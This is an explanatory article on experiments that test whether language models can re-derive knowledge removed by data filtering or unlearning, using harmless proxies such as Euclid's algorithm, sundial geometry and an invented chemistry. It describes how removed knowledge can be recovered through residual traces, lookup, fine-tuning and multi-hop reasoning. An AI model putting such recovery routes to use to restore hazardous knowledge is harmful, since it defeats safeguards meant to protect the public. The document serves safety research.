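# Using harmless subjects to test whether AI models can re-derive removed knowledge

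## What the experiment measures and why it uses harmless knowledge

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text, some of it relevant to biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. To prevent misuse, developers sometimes try to keep this knowledge out of a model or remove it after training. But a capable model might still work out the missing knowledge from everything else it has learned. Researchers can test for this safely by removing harmless knowledge, such as a well-known algorithm or all of medicine, and checking whether the model can re-derive it.

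The test bears on a particular kind of safety argument. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, use the name *inability argument* for any case that an AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any setting it might realistically be in. Where the supposed inability comes from missing knowledge, the argument runs like this:

1. The hazardous knowledge is absent from the model.
2. The model cannot get that knowledge back.
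3. Therefore the model cannot help anyone do the harm that depends on it.

The second premise, that a model cannot rebuild the knowledge it lost, often goes unstated. For example, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argued that removing hazardous knowledge makes a model safer even after a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the model's safety training), because the model lacks what a malicious user needs. This argument holds only if the second premise is true, which the experiment with harmless knowledge tests.

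*Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that some developers have cited the removal of training data to justify openly releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. OpenAI's documentation for one of its open-weight models, quoted in Fortune (2025), describes screening the training data for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Once the weights are public, anyone can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it, so the argument's second premise has to hold against whatever users try later.

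### Two ways of removing knowledge

Data filtering removes documents or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) from the training data before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter with two stages. The first stage checked documents for listed keywords, and about 92% contained too few to need a closer look. A small language model, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then read the rest and remove any it scored as too close to the target subject. Skipping this second stage makes the filter stricter, but it also removes harmless documents that share vocabulary with the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering a blunt instrument because each version of the model needs its own full training run and has one fixed set of gaps.

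Unlearning starts from a model that already has the knowledge. The developer splits the training data $\mathcal{D}$ into a forget set $\mathcal{D}_f$ and a retain set $\mathcal{D}_r = \mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{D}_f$, then trains the model further to remove the influence of $\mathcal{D}_f$ from its output without changing its performance on $\mathcal{D}_r$. *REDaCT* (2026) applies this definition to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, and also requires that the model not indirectly reconstruct the forgotten information in its chain of thought. Under that definition, a model that re-derives the answer has failed to unlearn it, even if it retains nothing of the forgotten text. It seems cleaner to treat retaining knowledge and re-deriving it as separate failures, since better erasure would fix only the first.

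Unlearning takes far less computation than a new training run, but it often suppresses knowledge without erasing it. In experiments by Anthropic and its collaborator AE Studio, a little fine-tuning (a short further round of training) easily restored knowledge that an unlearning method had supposedly removed, while knowledge removed by filtering was much harder to restore. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a similar weakness in safeguards that developers add to a finished model. Attackers can recover the capability because it is still in the model.

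### Four routes to a correct answer

Suppose researchers have removed a model's knowledge of Euclid's algorithm, an ancient method for finding the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. They ask the model for an efficient way to find that number, and it produces Euclid's method. The second premise appears to fail here, but the model could have reached the method in four ways.

A model that correctly answers a question about the removed subject may have recalled the answer from its training text instead of re-deriving it. In that case the removal did not work, and the experiment has not measured the model's ability to reason.

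Residual knowledge, meaning target knowledge that slipped past the filter or survived the unlearning, is harder to spot because it can remain in a model that fails every direct question on the subject. For example, a few stray lessons on continued fractions might be enough to preserve Euclid's algorithm, since they go through the same steps under another name. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found that after apparently successful unlearning, a linear formula applied to a model's internal activations could still recover information about the forgotten data. The paper compares the model before and after unlearning and counts the information that both versions share as residual. Models with more residual information tended to be more susceptible to known attacks that reconstruct the data. This is a problem for experimenters because a half-remembered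 step that surfaces during a long chain of thought looks just like a discovery.

A model can also look the answer up, with a search engine or in a document that the user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on questions about the removed material when given the relevant passage. Fine-tuning on the removed material also supplies the knowledge from outside. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, used it to restore the lost performance of even their largest filtered models for about 80 dollars of computing time. An experimenter can prevent lookup by withholding tools and documents, but a real attacker faces no such restriction, so a model that fails the experiment may still help someone who has the right papers.

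The remaining route is re-derivation, in which the model reaches the removed knowledge by reasoning from what it still has. For Euclid's algorithm the reasoning is short. Any number that divides both $a$ and $b$ also divides $a-b$, so for $a > b$

$$\gcd(a,b) = \gcd(a-b,\,b),$$

and repeated subtraction shrinks the numbers until they are equal. Starting from 48 and 18, the pairs run 30 and 18, 12 and 18, 12 and 6, 6 and 6, and the answer is 6. A model that understands division could find this without ever having read it. Re-derivation is the quantity the experiment is after, and the other three routes are contamination.

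Ordinary test scores don't distinguish between the ways a model can reach a correct answer. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, and said it had removed data related to cyberattacks from the model's training. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, against 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures. The difference measures how much the safety measures lowered the score. The points that remain could have come from text that the filter missed, the general coding skill that Moonshot kept on purpose, or reasoning that filled the gaps.

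Research on unlearning comes closer to isolating re-derivation, though only for short chains of reasoning. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) observes that a model which no longer recalls a fact can often recover it by multi-hop reasoning, which means combining related facts. For example, a model that has forgotten who someone's uncle is may still know who the person's mother is and who her brother is, and can infer the answer from those facts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested six unlearning algorithms on three models and found that supposedly forgotten knowledge leaked through such chains and was often easy to recover. But some of that leakage may be residual knowledge that an indirect question happens to elicit. The benchmark also covers explicit facts, and recovering a fact in two or three steps is very different from reinventing a technique.

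### The dispute over filtering

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had looked into filtering training data for chemical and biological weapons information and judged it a poor fit. He acknowledged filtering's main advantage, which is that an attacker gains nothing by jailbreaking a model or stealing its weights if the model has no dangerous knowledge. But when Anthropic filtered out only very specific information, such as material directly about these weapons, the models' abilities in the area fell relatively little. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought effective filtering would probably require removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful for science, and he expected filtering to become even less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred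 classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs.

Wei did not explain why narrow filtering had so little effect. The models may have filled the gaps by reasoning, which would count directly against the second premise of the inability argument. It is just as possible that the filter missed a lot, or that the tests rewarded general scientific skill that no narrow filter would remove.

Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied in a personal capacity that accounts from inside the companies are useful but that this one lacked the details needed to judge it. He asked how elaborate the filter was, whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones, and how much neighbouring knowledge the models had lost. He also asked whether the tests were textbook questions or realistic tasks, and whether the company had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler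 ones. His own results had been positive: the filtered models scored close to chance on questions about biological threats, with no notable loss in general biology. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an earlier Anthropic study by Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), had also been encouraging, and one participant in the discussion wondered what had changed.

O'Brien's questions were fair, but his positive results do not settle whether models can re-derive removed knowledge by reasoning either. His models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and answered single questions without any training in following instructions or reasoning at length, so they were poor candidates for re-derivation.

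Another participant found it plausible that stronger models generalise better and so infer the missing parts, which would make filtering matter less over time. Someone replied that this was plausible but that there seemed to be no evidence for it, and was told that a good argument is itself evidence. The argument was that people worked out every existing dangerous technology once, so a sufficiently intelligent model could do it again. This has some force, but people had laboratories and years of failed trials, whereas a model without tools has only its reasoning. One commenter suspected that inventing something in a chain of thought becomes disproportionately harder when the whole pattern is missing from what the model learned.

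Some earlier evidence bears on whether models can re-derive removed knowledge. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) asked whether a model could piece together censored knowledge from hints scattered across its training documents. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then state that the city was Paris and answer further questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. This was real inference from scattered data, but the model already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to match the unnamed city to it. Re-deriving a method that is absent from the training data requires more than this kind of matching.

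O'Brien (2026) has since become less confident. In a post that autumn, he worried that his paper had been too optimistic, and he predicted that aggressive filtering might work for a time but would fail as models improve. His stated reasons mostly concern lookup, where an attacker gives a filtered model the missing documents, and fine-tuning, where the attacker trains the model on them. These reasons do little to resolve the disagreement about re-derivation.

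### Why the knowledge is harmless

An experiment on real weapons knowledge could test the question directly, but it would be dangerous and hard to verify. The researchers would need an answer key, and writing one would mean collecting the dangerous material in one place. Li and colleagues declined to build a dataset of sensitive information because it would itself help attackers. Checking an unfamiliar answer might require a laboratory. If the model succeeded, its output would be a new hazard that nobody could responsibly publish, so other researchers would have to take the finding on trust.

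If the subject is Euclid's algorithm, a researcher can check the model's answer by running its code. The team can publish the questions, the answer key and all the failed attempts, which show where the model gets stuck. Outsiders can repeat the test on a stronger model the following year. Every question that O'Brien put to Wei would have a public answer. The drawback is that researchers must also infer from the results on the harmless subject what would happen with the hazardous one.

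Researchers use the word "proxy" for two different things. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark consists of 4,157 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that Li and colleagues describe as a precursor, neighbour or component of something hazardous. They distinguish three levels: general science that a model should keep, specialist knowledge that the benchmark tests, and hazardous information that it leaves out. An early funding proposal for the work on Manifund, a grant-making site, gave its aim as measuring precursors of dangerous behaviour that are not dangerous information in themselves. A precursor proxy is useful because a model that has lost the knowledge surrounding a hazard has probably lost the hazardous part too.

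A proxy domain is a harmless body of knowledge that stands in for a hazardous one. It need not be related to weapons, as long as removing it and trying to reason back to it pose a similar problem. Anthropic used both kinds of proxy in one experiment on removable knowledge: virology, which has a clear link to misuse, and a niche programming language, which stood in for specialised dual-use code. Precursor proxies such as virology are good for checking whether a removal worked, but worse for studying re-derivation. A model that succeeded would be reasoning its way towards the hazard, and the researchers might again be unable to share their results.

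Proxy domains come in four kinds. The smallest is a single technical result, as in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), where researchers made models unlearn well-known algorithms and then asked the models to reinvent them. The second kind is much larger and covers a whole subject, such as medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. The third is all knowledge after a chosen date. Researchers can train a model only on older text and test whether it reaches a later discovery. The fourth is an invented body of knowledge that no model can have read. An invented corpus can test re-derivation only if some of its facts follow from others. Earlier work on unlearning used fictional universes, but a model can't work out the name of a character in a novel by reasoning, because the name is arbitrary.

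## Choosing the knowledge and setting the boundary of what is removed

With any kind of proxy domain, researchers have to decide exactly what to remove and how much of the surrounding knowledge to remove with it. For example, a team might want to remove a model's knowledge of sundial design but keep its knowledge of astronomy and trigonometry.

A common type of sundial has a flat horizontal plate and a slanted rod that casts a shadow on it. Lines fan out from the foot of the rod, one for each hour. The designer needs the angle between each hour line and the noon line, which comes from the rule

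$$\tan(\text{angle}) = \sin(\text{latitude}) \times \tan(15^\circ \times \text{hours from noon}).$$

Three hours from noon, the last term is tan 45° = 1. At latitude 52°, the tangent of the angle is therefore sin 52°, or about 0.79, and the angle is about 38°.

A model that had lost everything about sundials could still derive this rule. The key idea is to set the rod parallel to the Earth's axis, so that the Sun appears to circle it at a steady 15 degrees an hour. The rod then rises from the plate at an angle equal to the latitude. Let $O$ be the foot of the rod and $P$ its tip, and imagine a second plate through $P$ at right angles to the rod. The two plates meet along an east-west line. The noon line crosses it at some point $Q$, and the line of the shadow $h$ hours later crosses it at $R$. Seen from $P$, the directions to $Q$ and $R$ differ by $15h$ degrees, so $QR = PQ\tan(15^\circ h)$.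 The triangle $OPQ$ has a right angle at $P$, so $PQ/OQ$ is the sine of the latitude. Seen from $O$, then,

$$\tan(\text{angle}) = \frac{QR}{OQ} = \frac{PQ}{OQ}\tan(15^\circ h) = \sin(\text{latitude})\times\tan(15^\circ h).$$

The geometry is simple, but the model would have to think of tilting the rod. It could not use geometry to derive the traditional names of dial types, such as *scaphe* for an ancient bowl-shaped dial.

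### What makes a subject usable

A usable subject has a clear boundary, so that researchers can list what they mean to remove and then check that it is gone. Without one, some of the knowledge can survive in texts that nobody thought to remove. A single algorithm is fairly easy to separate from other subjects. Medicine is harder because it overlaps with biology, nutrition and the news, so a team that removes it has to decide many doubtful cases.

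Researchers also need answers that a program can check. A human or AI judge may give credit to an answer that merely sounds right, or miss a correct one in an unfamiliar form, which is a real risk when the model has worked out the answer itself. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, the researchers ran the model's code against a set of tests. They matched the time limit to the speed of the target algorithm, so a program that gets the right answer by a much slower method fails. For sundials, a short script could compare the model's angles with the correct ones at random latitudes and hours.

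The targets should range from easy to hard. If every model passes or every model fails, researchers can't tell where the limit lies or whether newer models are moving it. Easy targets also help them spot a damaged model, since one that fails these may have lost more than the chosen subject. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* took difficulty ratings for its 20 algorithms from Luogu, a Chinese site for programming practice. These ratings are only a rough guide, because an algorithm that students find easy to implement may have been very hard to invent. A team using sundials as its subject could start with the tilt of the rod, go on to the horizontal plate and finish with a dial on a southwest-facing wall.

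The removed subject should include both items the model can derive from what it keeps and items it can't. Derivable items, such as the hour-line rule for sundials, test whether the model can re-derive what was removed. If the model can still supply arbitrary items, such as the word *scaphe*, it has probably kept some of the subject, and its correct answers on the derivable items may come from memory rather than reasoning.

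It also helps if texts on other subjects rarely mention the chosen one. Passing references can slip through a filter, and removing them all would mean deleting a lot of unrelated text. Unlearning has a similar problem, because popular knowledge is harder to remove than obscure knowledge, and the difference grows with the size of the model. Sundials meet this condition less well than one might expect, because a filter that looked for the word "sundial" would miss a formula that navigation textbooks give for right-angled triangles drawn on a sphere, $\tan b = \sin a \tan B$, which is the hour-line rule in different letters.

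These requirements conflict. Anything a model can derive from its other knowledge must be connected to other subjects, which makes its boundary unclear and scatters mentions of it. Arbitrary facts are easy to isolate, but a model can't re-derive them. An invented corpus eases the conflict because its makers write every document that mentions the subject.

### Yang's forget-closure

Removing the hour-line rule would achieve little if the model kept a worked example of it. In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Robert Yang (2025) proposed removing a result $T$ together with material like this, which he called its *forget-closure* $\mathcal{F}(T)$, and then asking the model to re-derive $T$ from what remained. An ablation is an experiment that removes part of a system to see what depended on it. Yang was interested in scientific discovery rather than safety, and wanted to know whether language models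 generate new knowledge or only recombine what they have memorised.

The forget-closure has five parts, which for the hypothetical sundial rule might look like this:

| Part of the forget-closure | Sundial example |
|---|---|
| Direct statements of the target, with proofs and code | The hour-line formula, its derivation, a program that draws dials |
| Paraphrases | The same rule explained in words |
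| Lemmas and building blocks that entail the target | The even 15-degree spacing of hour lines on a plate at right angles to the rod |
| Chains of inference that reconstruct the target indirectly | Instructions for projecting those evenly spaced lines onto the ground |
| Other formulations that give the same answer | The formula for right-angled triangles on a sphere |

Yang wants unlearning to remove this material from the model's parameters, not just discourage the model from repeating it. He would check by asking the model indirect questions about the target, looking for traces of it in the internal activations, and trying to bring it back with prompts or a little fine-tuning.

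In the re-derivation trial that follows, the experimenters give the model axioms or basic tools from outside the forget-closure and an environment for building an answer, such as one where it can write and test code. An external checker decides whether the result is correct. Yang counts a success only if nothing from the forget-closure leaked into it. He would report the share of successful trials together with the leakage checks. He would also report the model's scores on unrelated benchmarks, which should show whether unlearning damaged it in general.

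He sketched two pilots in fields where software can check the results. One uses a theorem of middling difficulty from number theory or combinatorics, chosen because its dependence on earlier results is clear. The team would remove the theorem, its variants and the lemmas it rests on. The model would then have to prove it again from basic axioms in a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks every step. A proof that relied on a remembered lemma would not count, but Lean would accept it, so the test depends on leakage checks to catch such proofs.

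The other pilot uses the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm (KMP), which finds a short pattern in a long text. Suppose the pattern is ABABC, and the search has matched ABAB when the next letter turns out not to be C. A naive search moves the pattern forward one place and restarts from its first letter. KMP uses the fact that ABAB both begins and ends with AB. It moves the pattern forward two places, where the first two letters already match, and continues from the third. The algorithm first computes a table from the pattern, called the *prefix function*, which gives the right shift for every position. For a text of length $n$ and a pattern of length $m$, KMP's running time grows with $n + m$, whereas a naive search can need about $n \times m$ comparisons.

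Yang would remove KMP with its explanations, code templates and paraphrases, ask the model for an efficient search method, and test the resulting program for correctness and speed. His description leaves unclear whether the prefix function would also be removed. He gives reasoning about prefix functions as an example of working from first principles, but the prefix function is the central idea of KMP, and a strict reading of his definition would put it in the forget-closure. A model that kept this idea would already have most of the algorithm instead of having to invent the idea itself.

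*Unlearning as Ablation* is a position paper, and Yang ran no experiment. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* later tested a version of the idea, and none of its three unlearned models recovered KMP without hints.

### Deep unlearning

Yang's five categories give researchers an idea of what to look for, but no way to know when they have found it all. For simple facts, *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) had already defined an exact test for this.

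They write a fact as a triple, such as (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross), which means that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the set of facts that the model knows and $\mathcal{R}$ a set of rules for inferring new facts from old ones. The *deductive closure* $\Omega(\mathcal{K}, \mathcal{R})$ is everything one has after applying the rules to $\mathcal{K}$ until they yield nothing new. An unlearning method that removes a set of facts $U$ has *deeply unlearned* the target $k$ if

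$$k \notin \Omega(\mathcal{K} \setminus U,\ \mathcal{R}),$$

which means that the remaining facts no longer imply it. If the method has removed $k$ but the other facts still imply it, the unlearning is only superficial.

In their example, the target is the fact about Camila's child, and the model also knows two related facts:

- Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.
- Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.

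Under one rule, if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y. Deleting only the target is not enough, because the other two facts imply it. Deleting the target along with either the marriage or the fact about Wyatt's father is enough, because neither fact implies the target on its own. Each of these pairs is a *minimal deep unlearning set*, which means that restoring either fact in the pair would make the target deducible again.

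Wu and colleagues then score a method by the share of a minimal set that it removed. Where several minimal sets exist, they use the one that the method covered best:

$$\text{Recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}.$$

This is recall in the statistical sense, the share of relevant items that a procedure catches, not a model's recall of its training text. A second metric, accuracy, is the share of facts outside that minimal set that the model still knows. In the three-fact example, a method that deletes only the target scores 1/2 for recall and 1 for accuracy. A method that deletes all three facts scores 1 for recall and 0 for accuracy. A perfect method deletes the target and one other fact, and scores 1 on both.

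None of the methods available in 2024 came close to that. The researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, wrote 48 rules to connect the relationships, and fine-tuned four models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on the facts. They tested four unlearning methods on 55 target facts, one at a time. Deeply unlearning a single fact could require removing more than ten others. No method averaged 0.8 on both metrics. Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the target text less likely, gave the best compromise. On Llama 2 7B, it preserved 77% of the other facts once the recall metric reached 0.8.

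These models are now old and their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the pattern of damage still matters. With gradient ascent, the two larger models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. Most of the losses were among the target's neighbouring facts, which a model would need to re-derive the target.

The rule in the example also has exceptions, since Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) extended deep unlearning to uncertain inferences like this one. For example, a model may have lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retained the facts that it has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. Meteorites form craters too, so the conclusion is likely but not certain. The researchers measured the model's confidence in each related fact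 and used a strong language model to judge how well the remaining facts supported the target. By this standard, the usual tests overestimated forgetting, and even low-confidence facts could reveal the target.

Researchers who look only for forward chains of facts when they set the boundary will leave other routes to the target open. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) builds its questions on six patterns of reasoning, including elimination and arguing backwards from a false consequence. One unlearning method cut an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy by 63.5% on questions that chain facts forwards, but by only 27.6% on questions that require arguing backwards.

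*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) focuses on what should survive. Its benchmark treats knowledge as a network in which one hop links two related things. To distinguish collateral damage from intended forgetting, it tests facts that are more than three hops from the forgotten answer and involve a different kind of relation. For instance, a model that should forget Einstein's Nobel Prize may keep his birthplace. For a study of re-derivation, however, the facts within three hops matter most, and a model could do well on the distant ones after losing every fact it needed to re-derive the answer.

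### Too narrow or too wide

The goal of deep unlearning is to make the target impossible to deduce, but a test of re-derivation must leave the model enough knowledge to deduce it. If researchers removed every chain of inference that leads to the target, as a literal reading of Yang's definition requires, the model would fail however well it reasoned. Yang avoids this by letting the model keep the axioms. But any provable theorem follows from its axioms by some chain, so he needs a rule, which he does not give, for how long a chain must be before it can stay.

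If the boundary is too narrow, the model can derive the answer in a trivial step, as it could derive the name of Camila's child if it kept the other two facts. The sundial team would have the same problem if it deleted the formula but left instructions for drawing the hour lines.

If the boundary is too wide, it also removes knowledge the model needs to re-derive the target. If the team also deleted the Sun's hourly motion and the tangent function, the model would almost certainly fail, but the failure would not be evidence about its ability to reason. Yang expects failure to reveal a limit of current systems, but it does so only if the model still has the knowledge required for the derivation.

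*Making LLMs Truly Forget* measured how much a model can lose when the boundary is wide. It used relationships between Harry Potter characters, and compared removing the target facts alone, the targets and every supporting fact its search found, or the targets and a *minimum cut*. A minimum cut is the set of supporting facts that breaks every chain the search found with the least estimated loss to the model. The model's confidence in each fact served as a rough measure of that loss. Two models released in 2026 scored as follows with gradient ascent. "Forgetting" measures how far the supporting chains weakened, "nearby" is the share of answers about neighbouring facts that stayed the same, and "reasoning" is the score on a set of hard reasoning problems.

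| Facts removed | Gemma 4 31B: forgetting | nearby | reasoning | Qwen3.5 27B: forgetting | nearby | reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.814 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| Targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |

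Removing all the supporting facts reduced Gemma's score to exactly zero, which suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, a worse failure than losing a few facts. Qwen lost many nearby facts but reasoned almost as well as before, so a wide boundary does not always cripple a model.

Gemma's collapse would also have been easy to miss. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 0.760 to 0.738. Yang suggested using part of MMLU to confirm that unlearning had not damaged a model. Gemma would probably have passed that check and then failed any test of re-derivation, and the experimenters could have mistaken a broken model for an intact one that was unable to reinvent the target. Testing reasoning separately would prevent this mistake, as would asking the model about each ingredient it should have kept.

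The minimum cut did much less damage to Gemma, though it also left more of the chains intact. It is still meant to make the target impossible to deduce, which would defeat the purpose of a re-derivation study. But such a study could use the same search to find the chains, then cut the short ones and leave a long one intact.

### Whether the forget-closure suits a safety test

Yang's decision to remove supporting lemmas makes sense for his question, which is whether a model can make discoveries. A claim that it can should face a hard test, and removing more makes a success more impressive. An inability argument is for the opposite conclusion, that the model cannot recover the knowledge. A cautious test of that conclusion should give the model at least as much to work with as a real filter would leave it. Removing more makes the model more likely to fail, which makes filtering look safer than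 it is.

Jerry Wei worries that broad filtering would make models less useful for science. Many of the lemmas that support a hazardous result presumably have ordinary scientific uses, so developers have good reason to keep them, and real filters probably leave many of them in. Yang's closure therefore probably removes too much for a safety test.

Some lemmas should still be removed. The prefix function appears mainly in writing about KMP and closely related algorithms, so a filter aimed at KMP would remove most explanations of it anyway. *DUSK* (2025), a framework for evaluating unlearning, gives a workable rule. The model should lose knowledge that appears only in the documents it is meant to forget, and keep knowledge that the retained documents also contain. Ideally, it would behave as if it had been trained only on the retained documents, which a perfect filter would also achieve.

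In the hypothetical sundial experiment, this rule sets a fairly definite boundary. The team would remove the hour-line formula in its sundial form, the tables of angles, the names of the dials and the trick of tilting the rod, assuming that only writing about sundials covers them. It would keep the Sun's motion, the tangent function and the formula for triangles on a sphere, although Yang's definition would require removing that last formula as another formulation of the same answer. Keeping it makes the hour-line rule easier to derive, but the model still has to recognise that a shadow on a flat plate is a problem about a sphere. If that seems to make the task too easy, the team can run the experiment with and without the spherical-triangle formula and compare the results.

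## Building an invented body of knowledge

Researchers who invent a subject know exactly what a model has read about it. They can also train a twin, a second copy of the model that gets all the invented documents except the ones containing the target. The corpus is usually small, so training the twin takes only a short round of fine-tuning.

The twin never learned the target knowledge, so if it answers correctly without looking anything up, it must have reasoned or guessed. Its score also shows how a model would perform after a perfect removal. Suppose the twin gets 30% of the missing results right, while a model that learned them and then went through unlearning gets 50%. The extra 20 points probably come from knowledge that the unlearning left behind.

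Research on unlearning adopted this comparison early. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned two small models on all of them and then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. Their twin, which they called a *retain model*, learned only about the remaining authors. For each question about a forgotten author, they computed a *truth ratio* from the probabilities that a model gave to different answers, adjusted for length:

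$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of several wrong answers}}{\text{probability of the right answer, reworded}}.$$

A low ratio means the model still favours the truth. No particular value counts as forgetting, so the researchers tested statistically whether the unlearned model's ratios had the same distribution as the twin's. None of the four unlearning methods passed when the task was to forget two authors. With more authors, the models that passed had become unusable. These unlearning methods are now old, but comparing the model with a twin is still a good test.

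### Facts that follow from nothing

TOFU cannot test re-derivation, however. One of its invented authors, Carmen Montenegro, writes mainly historical fiction, and nothing else a model knows implies this. That suits TOFU's purpose, which is to simulate a private person who wants a model to forget them. But if a team reused its biographies to study re-derivation, the model would fail every time, and the team might find that reassuring.

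The biographies also show how hard it is to invent truly arbitrary facts. Maini and colleagues told GPT-4 to base each name on the author's birthplace, gender and year of birth, so a name may hint at a birthplace. An early draft of 50 authors was even more predictable, because GPT-4 gave most of them birth years in the 1970s, heavily concentrated in 1975, and filled their book titles with words such as "echoes" and "shadows". A model could have scored well by guessing 1975, without remembering anything. The researchers fixed this by choosing the attributes themselves and leaving GPT-4 to write the text.

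### A fictional chemistry

A corpus for testing re-derivation needs laws that connect its facts. As an illustration, suppose a team invents seven substances and gives each a hidden number: nuv 0, brell 1, hesk 2, tavil 3, ambrin 4, oskern 5 and quorl 6. Two rules govern every mixture:

- The product is the substance whose number is the sum of the two, minus 7 if the sum is 7 or more.
- The mixture gives off heat if the sum is 7 or more, and otherwise stays cool.

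There are 28 possible mixtures, counting those of a substance with itself. The team keeps eight of them in the training text, scattered across invented laboratory notes, letters and exam questions:

| Mixture | Product | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| brell + brell | hesk | no |
| brell + hesk | tavil | no |
| brell + tavil | ambrin | no |
| brell + ambrin | oskern | no |
| brell + oskern | quorl | no |
| brell + quorl | nuv | yes |
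| hesk + hesk | ambrin | no |
| tavil + oskern | brell | yes |

The test withholds the hidden numbers, both rules and the other 20 mixtures, and the model has to predict what quorl and oskern produce. The key is that adding brell repeatedly produces all seven substances in turn, so each substance is equivalent to some number of brells. Quorl is six brells and oskern is five, which makes eleven. That is one full round of seven plus four, and four brells make ambrin, so the mixture produces ambrin. It also gives off heat because the count has passed seven. The last two rows of the table support this idea, since both products fit the count.

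The same rules supply targets of different difficulty. Finding a recipe is harder than predicting the result of a single mixture. To make brell from oskern alone, for example, the model has to work out that three portions are enough, because they total 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by seven. Finding a general law is probably harder still. One example is that seven portions of any one substance always end in nuv. The team would also include an arbitrary fact, such as the name of the fictional chemist who discovered hesk, to detect knowledge that the removal missed.

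A program can check that the questions have definite answers by trying all 5,040 ways to assign the numbers 0 to 6 to the seven substances. Only one assignment reproduces all eight rows. If the team left out the heat column, six would fit. All six predict the same products, so questions about mixtures would still have one right answer, but a question about tavil's number would not.

This check assumes the two rules, but the model has to guess them. Eight observations can't prove the rules, since others could fit too. For the target to follow by deduction, a team would need to leave the rules in the training text and withhold only their consequences. That version tests whether a model can follow a chain of reasoning, while withholding the rules as well tests whether it can discover them, which is closer to reinventing a technique.

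The substances' names need to be chosen as carefully as the rules. If the team had named the substances in alphabetical order of their hidden numbers, the model could have worked out the numbers from the names. Training another copy of the model on the same notes, but with the products shuffled at random, would show how well it can do from luck and the style of the text alone. Blind guessing gets about one product in seven right.

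### What models infer without being told

A model trained on the eight rows might work out the law before anyone asks it a question. *Connecting the Dots*, whose experiment with the unnamed city showed that a model can identify Paris from distances alone, included five tasks of this kind. In each one, the researchers fine-tuned a model on many small pieces of evidence about something hidden, then asked about it directly. The model could not write out any reasoning. These are the main results for GPT-3.5:

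| Task | Evidence in the training text | What the model had to give | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions to cities at least 2,000 km away | The unnamed city | Right 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single coin flips | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but the probabilities separated a 0.7 coin from a 0.8 coin in 22 of 24 models |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of 19 functions | A definition of each function | Right for most of the simple ones, weak on more complex ones |
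| Mixture of functions | Outputs from two functions, with no names attached | Which two functions | Poor, though better than the baseline |
| Parity learning | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value |

The baselines guard against lucky answers. A model might give $x + 14$ as the definition of any function simply because it is natural to write. So the researchers also measured how often the model gave that definition when they asked about the other functions. A model that always gave one of the 19 definitions, regardless of which function it was asked about, would average 1 in 19. The untrained model would have been too easy to beat as a baseline, since it often refused to answer.

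The functions task comes closer to re-derivation than the city task does. The models could define even a function such as $x + 883$, which is unlikely to have appeared often in their earlier training. They could also work out a function's input from its output, although the training text only went from input to output. Combining two learned functions was harder. The models beat the baseline by 6 percentage points when they had to apply one function to the result of another, and by 20 when they had to add or subtract the two.

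Results varied a good deal between training runs and with the wording of the question. The researchers called the ability unreliable and thought models of the time were unlikely to show it in cases that mattered for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and both models are now several generations old.

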